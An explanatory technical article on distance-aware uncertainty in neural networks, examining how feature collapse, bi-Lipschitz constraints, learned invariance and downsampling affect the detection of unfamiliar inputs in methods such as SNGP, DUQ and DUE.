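# Distance awareness and learned invariance in neural representations

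## How neural networks use distance to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A neural network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. In driving, medical diagnosis and other uses where a wrong answer does harm, designers want the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand the decision to a person. One family of methods measures how far an input lies from the training data and reports higher uncertainty as that distance grows. Researchers call this property distance awareness. Most of these methods measure distance in the network's learned representation of the input, so they work only as well as that representation allows.

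*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot for a weather service. Users can type anything, and for each message the chatbot must either call one of its weather functions or abstain, for example by passing the message to a member of staff. It can go wrong by passing on every message with a spelling mistake, or by answering a question about mortgages as though it were about rain.

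Driverless cars have made both errors. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion. In November 2026, the company recalled its cars over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police road block. These cases show the consequences of the two errors, but they are not evidence for or against using distance to measure unfamiliarity.

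According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should defer to an expert when its own expected error exceeds the expert's expected error plus the cost of asking. This rule is hard to apply to kinds of input absent from the training data, because nobody has measured the system's error on them.

### Why a softmax classifier can be confident far from its data

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor f turns an input x into a vector of features f(x), and the output layer turns those features into a prediction. In a standard classifier, the output layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that add to one. The largest probability is the model's confidence.

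Low confidence can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as high for a previously unseen input and lower once that input joins the training set. Label uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the input. A scrawled digit that could be a 3 or an 8 stays ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on. Softmax probabilities can express label uncertainty because the training set includes ambiguous examples, but it includes no unfamiliar inputs from which the network could learn to express epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data could give the same unfamiliar input sharply peaked probabilities, nearly even ones, or anything in between.

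*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks becomes overconfident far from the data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually stays in one region, where the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed. The gap between the top score and every other score therefore grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability tends to 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means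 that α must be larger before the probability gets close to 1.

The theorem requires a mild condition (no two classes may share the same weights in a region) and inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly cover images. But overconfidence can also occur with bounded inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that a score that is a weighted sum of features reflects how far the input lies from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from both that boundary and every training example, and the classifier will then be confident about it.

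Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, where each class score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. Far from all the training points, every term and therefore every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on how the scores change with distance from the data, not on softmax alone.

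### What distance awareness means

The formal definition comes from the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, which introduced a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). A predictive distribution p(y|x) is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its uncertainty, such as its variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND)), where d(x, X_IND) = E‖x − x′‖².

Here X_IND is the part of the input space that the training data come from, E is the average over points x′ in X_IND, and v is a monotonic function (increasing, in this case). The double bars denote a "suitable" distance, which for sentences is intended to be difference in meaning.

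The definition averages the squared distances from an input x to all the training data. With ordinary Euclidean distance, E‖x − x′‖² equals ‖x − μ‖² plus a constant, where μ is the mean of the training data, so the definition, taken literally, measures distance from a single point. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a ring of radius 1. The empty centre of the ring gets the value 1 and a point on the ring gets 2, so the centre counts as more familiar than the data. The later journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), averages the distances without squaring them, but the centre still gets the lower value, 1 compared with about 1.27 on the ring.

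Distance to the nearest training point avoids the problem, because it is 1 at the centre and 0 on the ring. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) adopts this form and requires that uncertainty never fall as an input moves away from its nearest training point. This is probably also closer to the intended meaning in the SNGP paper. The paper's standard example of a distance-aware model, the Gaussian process, can be certain on the ring and uncertain at its centre, which the paper's formula would forbid under Euclidean distance. It is therefore sensible to read the definition loosely and call a model distance aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data, under a stated distance.

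Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. Suppose that the labels of inputs outside X_IND could be anything. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then a mixture of the model's own prediction, weighted by the probability that x belongs to X_IND, and a uniform distribution over all classes, which gets the remaining weight. A model that follows this rule must estimate the probability of membership, and distance is one way to do so. The proof does not specify which distance to use. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2022 version that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic. For example, if a classifier with a "truck" class is given a pickup truck for the first time, spreading the probability evenly over all classes would be excessive.

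### Two output layers that measure distance

The simpler design compares an input with one centre per class. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which drops the softmax and gives each class c a centre e_c and a weight matrix W_c. The layer computes K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²), where f(x) is the input's feature vector, n is the length of the centre vector and σ sets the length scale. K_c is 1 when the transformed features sit on the centre and falls towards 0 as they move away. Training pulls each example towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from the others, while each centre follows a running average of its class's features. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c, and the distance to that class's centre is the uncertainty.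 Since the values need not add to one, they can all be close to zero, which indicates that no known class fits. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that an ambiguous input halfway between two centres is far from both, and so looks much like an unfamiliar one.

A Gaussian process output layer measures distance to the training examples themselves. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. In SNGP the kernel is exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²/2), which is 1 when the features f(x) and f(x′) are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Before training, the score at every input has variance 1. Each training example lowers the variance for inputs with similar features. The remaining variance at a new input is 1 − kᵀVk, where k lists the kernel values between that input and each training example,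 and V is a matrix determined by the training data. With a single noise-free example at feature distance r, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at r = 0, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. SNGP then averages the softmax over the likely range of scores, so a large variance makes the class probabilities more equal.

The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so large datasets require an approximation. SNGP uses a fixed number of random cosine functions, while a rival method, DUE, uses a small set of learned stand-in points. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that with the random functions, uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even where there are no data. In its one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty is high inside a gap in the data after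 training on a thousand examples, but after a million it is as low there as anywhere else.

### What the features must preserve

Both layers see only features. If f has moved an unfamiliar input next to familiar ones, an accurate measurement of feature distance gives the wrong answer. Hence the condition that most of this literature places on the feature extractor:

L1 d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L2 d(x, y), with L1 above zero.

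A map with this property is bi-Lipschitz. If L1 is 0.5 and L2 is 2, two inputs at distance 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound, called sensitivity, ensures that inputs far apart get features far apart. This prevents feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. The upper bound, called smoothness, ensures that nearby inputs get nearby features, so a trivial disturbance such as faint noise in an image can't change the features much. Smoothness alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. As van Amersfoort and colleagues note in the DUQ paper, a function that maps every input to the same point satisfies the upper bound for any L2.

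The inequality guarantees that an input at least D away from every training input has features at least L1·D away from every training feature. However, it does not preserve the ranking of inputs by distance. With the same constants, an input at distance 1 from its nearest training point may end up 2 away in feature space, while an input at distance 3 ends up only 1.5 away. The bi-Lipschitz condition therefore rules out collapse but does not ensure distance awareness in the strict sense unless L1 and L2 are nearly equal. How closely trained networks satisfy the condition is an empirical question, and *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still introduces it as an assumption.

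Feature collapse is usually illustrated with the two-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one crescent per class. The background is shaded to show the model's confidence. Ideally, the model is confident on the crescents and unsure everywhere else, including the gap between them. An ordinary softmax network is unsure only along a thin line between the classes. Replacing its output layer with a Gaussian process does not fix this. Liu and colleagues plotted the features in their 2022 paper and found that the unconstrained network had put points from the crescents close to points from an empty part of the plane, so the Gaussian process was confident in the empty part too. They then used a network in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and added spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. With these changes,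 the model was confident only on the crescents.

Training naturally produces collapse because the usual loss rewards only separating the classes. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two round clusters and marked a point in the empty space away from them with a star. The network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, which is enough to separate two classes, and the star landed on top of one class's data, where no later layer could tell them apart. Training the features together with a Gaussian process can even encourage collapse, because the objective includes a complexity penalty that falls as the training features line up.

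### Which changes should count

Discarding some information about the input is useful. Invariance means that features stay the same when the input changes in a given way, as when a photograph of a cat and the same photograph shifted three pixels to the left produce identical features. Nuisance variation is change in the input that does not alter the correct answer, such as typing a question to the weather chatbot in capital letters. Invariance to nuisance variation helps a network generalise, but it violates the lower half of the inequality whenever the distance d between the two versions of the input is greater than zero.

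Once a model is in use, its inputs can also drift away from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the inputs are about, as when customers start asking the weather chatbot about mortgages. A covariate shift, or surface change, alters how inputs look or are worded but not their correct labels. For example, when customers start dictating their messages, the punctuation disappears but the requests stay the same. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, so it covers both kinds of shift. A detector that flags every dictated message fits this definition but is of no use to the weather service.

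Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three familiar inputs unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.9, it ranks five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83. Whoever builds the test decides which inputs count as unfamiliar. If those inputs differ from the familiar ones in both subject and lighting, a detector can reach an AUROC of 1 by responding to the lighting alone.

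## Why preserving distance and learning invariance seem to conflict

Recognising unfamiliar inputs and generalising to new ones seem to call for opposite kinds of features. The argument has three premises:

1. To recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably, a network needs features that keep distant inputs apart.
2. To generalise well, a network needs features that bring together inputs differing only by nuisance variation.
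3. Some inputs that differ only by nuisance variation are far apart.

If all three hold, no single feature extractor can do both jobs.

Nuisance variation can cover large distances. For example, suppose a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the pattern by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the Euclidean distance between the two versions is √1024 = 32, the largest possible distance between two greyscale images of this size.

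Suppose the feature extractor is exactly invariant, so that f(x) = f(y) for an image x and its shifted copy y. The lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition then becomes L1 d(x, y) ≤ 0. Since d(x, y) is positive, L1 must be zero.

Approximate invariance leads to a similar problem. Suppose the shifted copy lies 10 units from the original and its features may move by at most 0.1. Then L1 is at most 0.1/10 = 0.01. For a picture of a new object, also 10 units away, the condition guarantees a feature distance of only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, no more than the shift may produce. Multiplying all the features by 100 doesn't help, because both distances rise to 10. The new object's features may lie much further from the original's, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

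### An extreme value of an irrelevant variable

In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example in which the training data do not determine whether an input should count as unfamiliar. Each input is two numbers, x1 and x2, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, except that noise occasionally flips it, so the best possible classifier uses x1 alone. If this classifier receives the input (1, 1000) after training, it ignores x2, which is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, and predicts the positive label as usual.

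Whether the classifier should ignore x2 depends on what x2 measures. If both inputs are medical readings, an abnormal x2 matters and the system should report it. If x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases. A model of how probable each input is would not distinguish them either, since it would assign x2 = 1000 the same low probability in both.

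The same choice arises in setting a Gaussian process's length scales, which determine how far apart two inputs must be before the model treats them as unrelated. With a separate length scale for each variable, the kernel for two inputs differing by Δ1 in x1 and Δ2 in x2 is exp(−Δ1²/2ℓ1² − Δ2²/2ℓ2²). If both length scales are 1, the kernel between (1, 1000) and every training example is effectively zero, so the model returns its prior, which gives the two labels equal probability. If ℓ2 is 100,000, the kernel between (1, 1000) and a training example at (1, 0) is 0.99995, and the model is about as confident as it would be at (1, 0).

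Fitting the length scales to the data does not resolve the conflict, because the data are evidence that x2 is irrelevant between roughly −3 and 3, but not at 1000. Since x2 has no effect on the label, the fit will favour a long ℓ2. But in a sample of a thousand examples, two values of x2 rarely differ by more than about 7. Once ℓ2 reaches 100, such a difference changes the kernel by less than 0.3%, so lengthening ℓ2 further hardly affects the fit, but it greatly changes the prediction at (1, 1000). With ℓ2 at 100, the kernel there is at most about e⁻⁵⁰ and the model returns its prior, while with ℓ2 at 100,000 the model is confident.

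The same thing happens with more realistic kernels. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) compares Gaussian processes whose kernels correspond to neural networks of different architectures. All fitted the training task well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) describes a related experiment on data that form two concentric rings. A Gaussian process with the usual distance-based kernel was uncertain in the centre and in the gap between the rings, as a detector should be, but the ReLU networks were not. The kernel, which the designer chose before seeing any data, determined where the model was uncertain.

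### Detection does not require preserving every distance

The argument for the first premise is the danger of feature collapse. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that an unconstrained feature extractor can place two inputs anywhere in feature space. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) goes further, calling the bi-Lipschitz property "an indispensable inductive bias" without which detection is impossible in principle.

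But a feature extractor can lack the bi-Lipschitz property and still keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. In the two-variable example, let

f(x1, x2) = (x1, max(|x2| − 5, 0)).

The second feature is zero whenever x2 lies between −5 and 5, as it does in all but about one in two million draws. Within that range f does not depend on x2, so L1 is zero. But f maps (1, 1000) to (1, 995), which is far from the features of every training example, so any output layer that measures distance will detect that the input is unusual.

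The bi-Lipschitz condition is therefore stronger than detection requires. A detector only needs a gap between unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones, but the condition applies to every pair of inputs, including two photographs of the same cat. The condition is appealing because nobody has to say in advance which changes matter. The function above, by contrast, works only because its designer decided that an extreme x2 deserves attention. If x2 were irrelevant to the task, such as the temperature of a distant planet, the same function would produce false alarms.

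### Generalisation does not require discarding information

The best-known theoretical argument for the second premise is the information bottleneck. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a network should keep what predicts the label and discard everything else. They express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For an input X, features Z and label Y, the aim is to minimise

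I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. The ideal features hold all the information that the input contains about the label and as little else as possible. In the two-variable example the sign of x1 is enough, a single bit.

Tishby and Zaslavsky give a statistical argument that compression helps generalisation. With n training examples, the estimate of how well the features predict the label can be wrong by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes and K is the effective number of distinct feature values, about 2 to the power I(X; Z). Each extra bit the features keep doubles K, so keeping the same bound requires four times as many examples. They conclude that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". This does not quite follow, because the bound limits the error of compressed features but does not show that uncompressed features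 do badly.

If networks did compress this thoroughly, detection would suffer. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider an input made of two independent parts, with a training task that depends on only one. They prove that features which suffice for the task and minimise the bottleneck objective contain no information about the other part, because any such information would increase I(X; Z) without increasing I(Z; Y). To illustrate this, they trained a network on photographs of faces without using labels, then tested whether it could detect unfamiliar facial expressions. It failed, and sensitivity maps showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth. They also cite a theorem by Federici and colleagues that for any representation which loses information, there is some label it can no longer predict.

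However, the theorem about independent parts does not rule out a feature that detects x2 = 1000, even when compression is nearly perfect. Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, so it is hardly affected by how features respond to inputs that almost never occur there. The second feature in the function above is zero for almost all training inputs, so it carries almost no information about them, and removing it would barely improve the bottleneck objective. But ordinary training does not reward a network for developing such a feature.

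It is also unclear how much networks compress, or whether compression is why they generalise. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, reported that small networks first fit the labels and then go through a long compression phase. Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in ReLU networks, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that these networks still generalised well. Later work found compression in some ReLU networks, and the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the reverse case, a network that compresses its input but generalises poorly.

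*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature extractor that has memorised the label of every training example and outputs it as its only feature. This feature is as compressed as possible, but it is useless on new inputs. The paper's bound on the gap between training and test error therefore contains two terms. One measures how much the features retain about the input beyond its label, and the other measures how much the learned extractor depends on the particular training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that compression is one way to control the error, but not a necessary one.

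Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, look for simplicity in the network's weights instead. They train on a growing share of the data, use each intermediate model's predictions to encode the next block of labels, and count how many more bits this takes than encoding the same labels with the final model. The correlation between this count and the generalisation gap was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Weights can be simple in this sense even if the features retain the whole image.

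### Networks that discard nothing until the last step

Invertible networks, whose input can be computed exactly from their features, provide the most direct evidence against the need to discard information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built one, *i-RevNet*, for image classification. Each block splits its input into two halves, adds a function of one half to the other, and passes both on. Because the first half is unchanged, one can recompute the function from the block's output and subtract it to recover the second half. The network can lose information only at the end, when it averages over positions in the image and projects the result onto the classes.

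On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version had a top-1 error of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer residual network, but it used 181 million parameters compared with the standard network's 26 million. A second version, with 29 million parameters, had an error of 26.7%. So a network can classify difficult images well while its features retain all the information in the image, although it may need to be larger or have a somewhat higher error.

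Ordinary image classifiers lose information as they process an image. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, counting only filters wider than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. The loss depended mainly on how narrow a layer was relative to the variety in its input, and the effect of training differed between architectures. Much of the loss may therefore be a by-product of the architecture and not help the network generalise.

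Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states. Two states can coincide only for parameter values that random initialisation avoids with probability one and gradient descent does not reach. They found no coinciding states in billions of comparisons across six models. Two wordings of the same question therefore have different hidden states, even when the model gives both the same answer.

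None of this makes these networks distance aware. The function f(x1, x2) = (x1, x2/1,000,000) is invertible, but it maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000), which are 1,000 apart, to features only 0.001 apart. Jacobsen and colleagues found a milder form of this in their network. They measured how far its features move when a typical image changes slightly in each of about 150,000 independent directions. The 10,000 directions with the largest effect accounted for 97% of the total squared movement, which implies that a change of the same size in one of the other directions typically moves the features about a twentieth as far. For language models, the number of possible prompts is finite, so the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that some L1 above zero exists, but it could be far too small to be useful.

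Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried an invertible feature extractor with DUQ. It worked well on the two-moons data, but on larger image datasets they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. However, the second premise is too strong, because generalisation requires only that nuisance variation leave the *prediction* unchanged, and the features can still record that variation.

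Accuracy also doesn't reliably show which differences between inputs a network has preserved. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks performed equally well on the two-moons data although only one had collapsed features. Training often removes more differences between inputs than invariance requires. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all inputs of one class nearly identical features. If a classifier does this to photographs of dogs, it removes most of the differences between breeds as well as those due to lighting.

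### Ways out of the conflict

One response is to change the distance d so that it is zero between an image and its shifted copy, as the quotient distance does. Invariance then places no limit on L1. The choice of d matters because both bounds use it. If d is pixel distance, the upper bound limits the response to every small change, meaningful or not, and the lower bound forces a response to every large one, including a shift. This counts against the suggestion by Liu and colleagues, in the SNGP paper, that the two bounds together already tend to preserve a meaningful distance. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) points out that spectral normalisation, which SNGP relies on, corresponds to Euclidean distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

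Another option is to keep all the information in the features and let the output layer ignore what it does not need. DUQ's class weight matrices allow this, since each can disregard different features. But if the uncertainty is computed from the same weighted features, the information is still lost, just one layer later, because a matrix that removes x2 also removes the value 1000. A second output that measures distance over all the features avoids this. The classifier can then give the right label for (1, 1000) while the uncertainty output flags the input, though it will also flag the planet's temperature. Separating prediction from uncertainty removes the conflict between accuracy and detection, but the uncertainty output still has to distinguish new content from nuisance variation.

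The two jobs can be separated further by using different features for each. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides. If every training image is a satellite photograph, that fact does not help to tell forests from rivers, so training does not reward the classifier for representing it. The paper's remedy first uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, to reject anything too far from the training images in DINOv2's feature space. A detector that uses the classifier's features then looks for unfamiliar classes among the remaining images.

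The table gives average AUROC over ten datasets. The classifier is a fine-tuned residual network, and the measure of unfamiliarity is distance to nearby training examples.

| Features used | Unfamiliar classes, same kind of image | Different kind of image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier only | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2 only | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2, then classifier | 0.758 | 0.992 |

The two sets of features have different strengths, and using them in turn preserves nearly all of both. The 0.911 also shows that the classifier kept some information about the kind of image. The paper's theorem predicts that complete compression would remove all such information, and features without it would have scored close to 0.5. These averages exclude one dataset, of rocks, where outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop raised the rejection threshold so far that many foreign images passed.

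Finally, a designer can compromise by keeping L1 above zero and letting the features move a little under nuisance variation, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. This is reliable only if new content lies further from the training data than nuisance variation does, under the distance that the network preserves. Suppose again that L1 is 0.01 and that a shift of 10 units moves the features by 0.1. A new object 50 units away must then move them by at least 0.5, five times as much as the shift. A new object only 5 units away may move them by as little as 0.05, half as much as the shift.

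## What networks trained to preserve distance keep, and at what cost

SNGP, DUE and DUQ try to balance sensitivity and invariance. SNGP and DUE do this through the network's architecture, while DUQ adds a term to the training loss. Neither technique makes image networks bi-Lipschitz, but both affect which differences between inputs the features retain.

### How residual connections preserve distance

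A residual block adds a correction g to its input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g is a contraction, meaning that the corrections for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs, with L less than 1. The corrections can then cancel only part of the original difference:

(1 − L)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖.

With L at 0.9, inputs 10 apart give outputs between 1 and 19 apart.

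Designers use spectral normalisation to make g a contraction. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* describes the technique as dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Multiplying the result by 0.9 limits the layer's stretch factor to 0.9. ReLU units never increase a distance, so a correction built from such layers is a contraction.

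Spectral normalisation by itself limits only how much a layer can stretch distances. The matrix that maps (x1, x2) to (x1, 0) has a largest singular value of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged even though it erases x2. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, which passes on a copy of the input. Some applied papers overlook this. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which uses SNGP on images of tissue slides, calls spectral normalisation "equivalent" to imposing both bounds.

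The guarantee also weakens with depth, because the bounds of successive blocks multiply. After twelve blocks with L at 0.9, the lower bound is 0.1 to the twelfth power, or one trillionth of the original distance. Trained networks may preserve far more distance than this worst case, but how much has to be measured.

*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, by Smith, Huang and colleagues, shows that the argument does not apply to the image networks it has been used to justify. Those networks reduce the number of dimensions, but a residual block can only add its input to its output if the two have the same size. Earlier methods also typically set L, the limit on each layer's stretch, between 3 and 6, because looser limits worked better in practice. If L is 3, the lower bound is −2 times the original distance, which guarantees nothing because distances are never negative.

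### Why reducing dimensions forces some collapse

Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n-dimensional space to a space of fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never sends two different points to the same place, and by a classical theorem of topology, no such map into fewer dimensions exists. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

A walker on a hillside can follow a contour line a long way without changing altitude, because altitude reduces two coordinates to one number. Similarly, a neural network with fewer features than input values can miss some changes to its input. Near any input, small changes affect the features approximately linearly, so with n input values and m features, at least n − m independent directions of change leave the features the same, to a first approximation. DUQ's network for CIFAR-10 photographs takes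 3,072 input values and produces 512 features, so every image has at least 2,560 such directions.

One can construct two distant inputs with almost the same features by taking a step of length ε in one of these directions, recalculating the directions, and repeating. Each step changes the features by an amount of order ε². A path of length C takes C/ε steps, so the total change is of order Cε, which shorter steps can make as small as desired. If the steps keep pointing roughly the same way, the path ends far from where it began.

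A network can avoid the theorem's restriction when the data occupy only a thin surface within the input space. Photographs of one object on a turntable, for example, vary with a single angle, however many pixels they have. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) imposes the bi-Lipschitz condition only on such a surface and measures distance along it. Its training loss penalises pairs of examples that are far apart on the surface but close in feature space.

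This preserves the structure of the data, but it helps less with recognising unfamiliar inputs, which may lie off the surface. The theorem still applies to the full input space around every training image, so an input off the surface can have the same features as a familiar one. When Zhan and colleagues call their method robust to distribution shift, they mean that the examples may be spread differently over the same surface.

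### What survives downsampling

If image networks cannot be bi-Lipschitz, something else must explain why methods such as SNGP succeed. Smith and colleagues look for an explanation in the difference between coarse and fine patterns.

Image networks usually shrink their feature maps in several stages. Each stage is equivalent to an ordinary layer that preserves the map's size, followed by a step that keeps only, say, every second row and column. This step preserves broad patterns but loses those that alternate too quickly for the remaining pixels to represent. The one-pixel stripes in the previous section become solid black if the network keeps the black columns, and the shifted copy becomes solid white. Blurring the image before discarding pixels, as Smith and colleagues do, turns both into the same even grey.

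The blurred version is invariant to the shift, even though the two striped images were as far apart as greyscale images of that size can be. But blurring also removes the difference between a striped cloth and a grey one.

For broad patterns, the residual argument can be partly repaired. Let H be a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and removes fine ones. The aim is to show that a block preserves the distance between the filtered inputs Hx and Hy, in three steps:

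1. A convolution strengthens or weakens each spatial frequency separately, so it cannot turn fine detail into a broad pattern. With spectral normalisation it also cannot enlarge the low-frequency difference between two inputs.
2. A ReLU sets some values to zero, which mixes frequencies and could enlarge that difference. Smith and colleagues show that it does not if the difference between the two inputs is dominated by low frequencies, meaning that the low band holds at least as much of the difference as any other band of equal width.
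3. The correction g therefore shrinks the low-frequency difference and cannot cancel it. At least a fraction 1 − L of the difference remains after the block, and downsampling leaves it intact.

A network that shrinks its feature maps by a factor of four overall can preserve patterns this way up to a quarter of the highest frequency in the image. But the dominance condition must hold for the inputs to every block, not only for the original images, and Smith and colleagues do not prove that it does.

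Fine detail can still survive downsampling if an earlier layer converts it into something coarser. A filter that detects stripes, followed by a ReLU, responds throughout a striped region, and blurring turns those responses into an even patch that downsampling preserves. But training develops such a filter only if stripes help with the task. Training a network to sort machine parts by shape doesn't favor filters that preserve hairline cracks, even though a crack may be what makes a new part unusual. These networks are therefore already insensitive to some fine detail, which may include detail needed to recognize an unusual input.

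### Checks on trained networks

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For pairs of images, they checked whether each block's correction shrank the low-frequency difference. With limits of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, it did so for every pair they checked. With a limit of 6, it did so for 95% of pairs in the first block and 92% in the second. With a limit of 9, it did so for 85% of pairs in the second block.

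The dominance condition held much less often, for 86% of pairs at the input but only 18% to 54% in later layers. The conclusion therefore holds in more cases than the proof covers. It is also unclear whether spectral normalisation is responsible, because networks trained without it did about as well as those with a limit of 9, and on CIFAR-10 there were no violations at any setting, with or without normalisation. The check is also weak evidence of how much distance survives, since a correction only 1% smaller than the difference would pass and could still cancel almost all of it.

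The same networks' accuracy and detection results provide no evidence that a strict limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks on photographs. The table shows three of the settings. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Result | Limit of 0.9 | Limit of 3 | No spectral normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on FashionMNIST | 90.6% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
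| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.956 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.902 |

The differences for MNIST and SVHN were small compared with the variation between training runs. For CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, the strictest limit did clearly worse than no limit.

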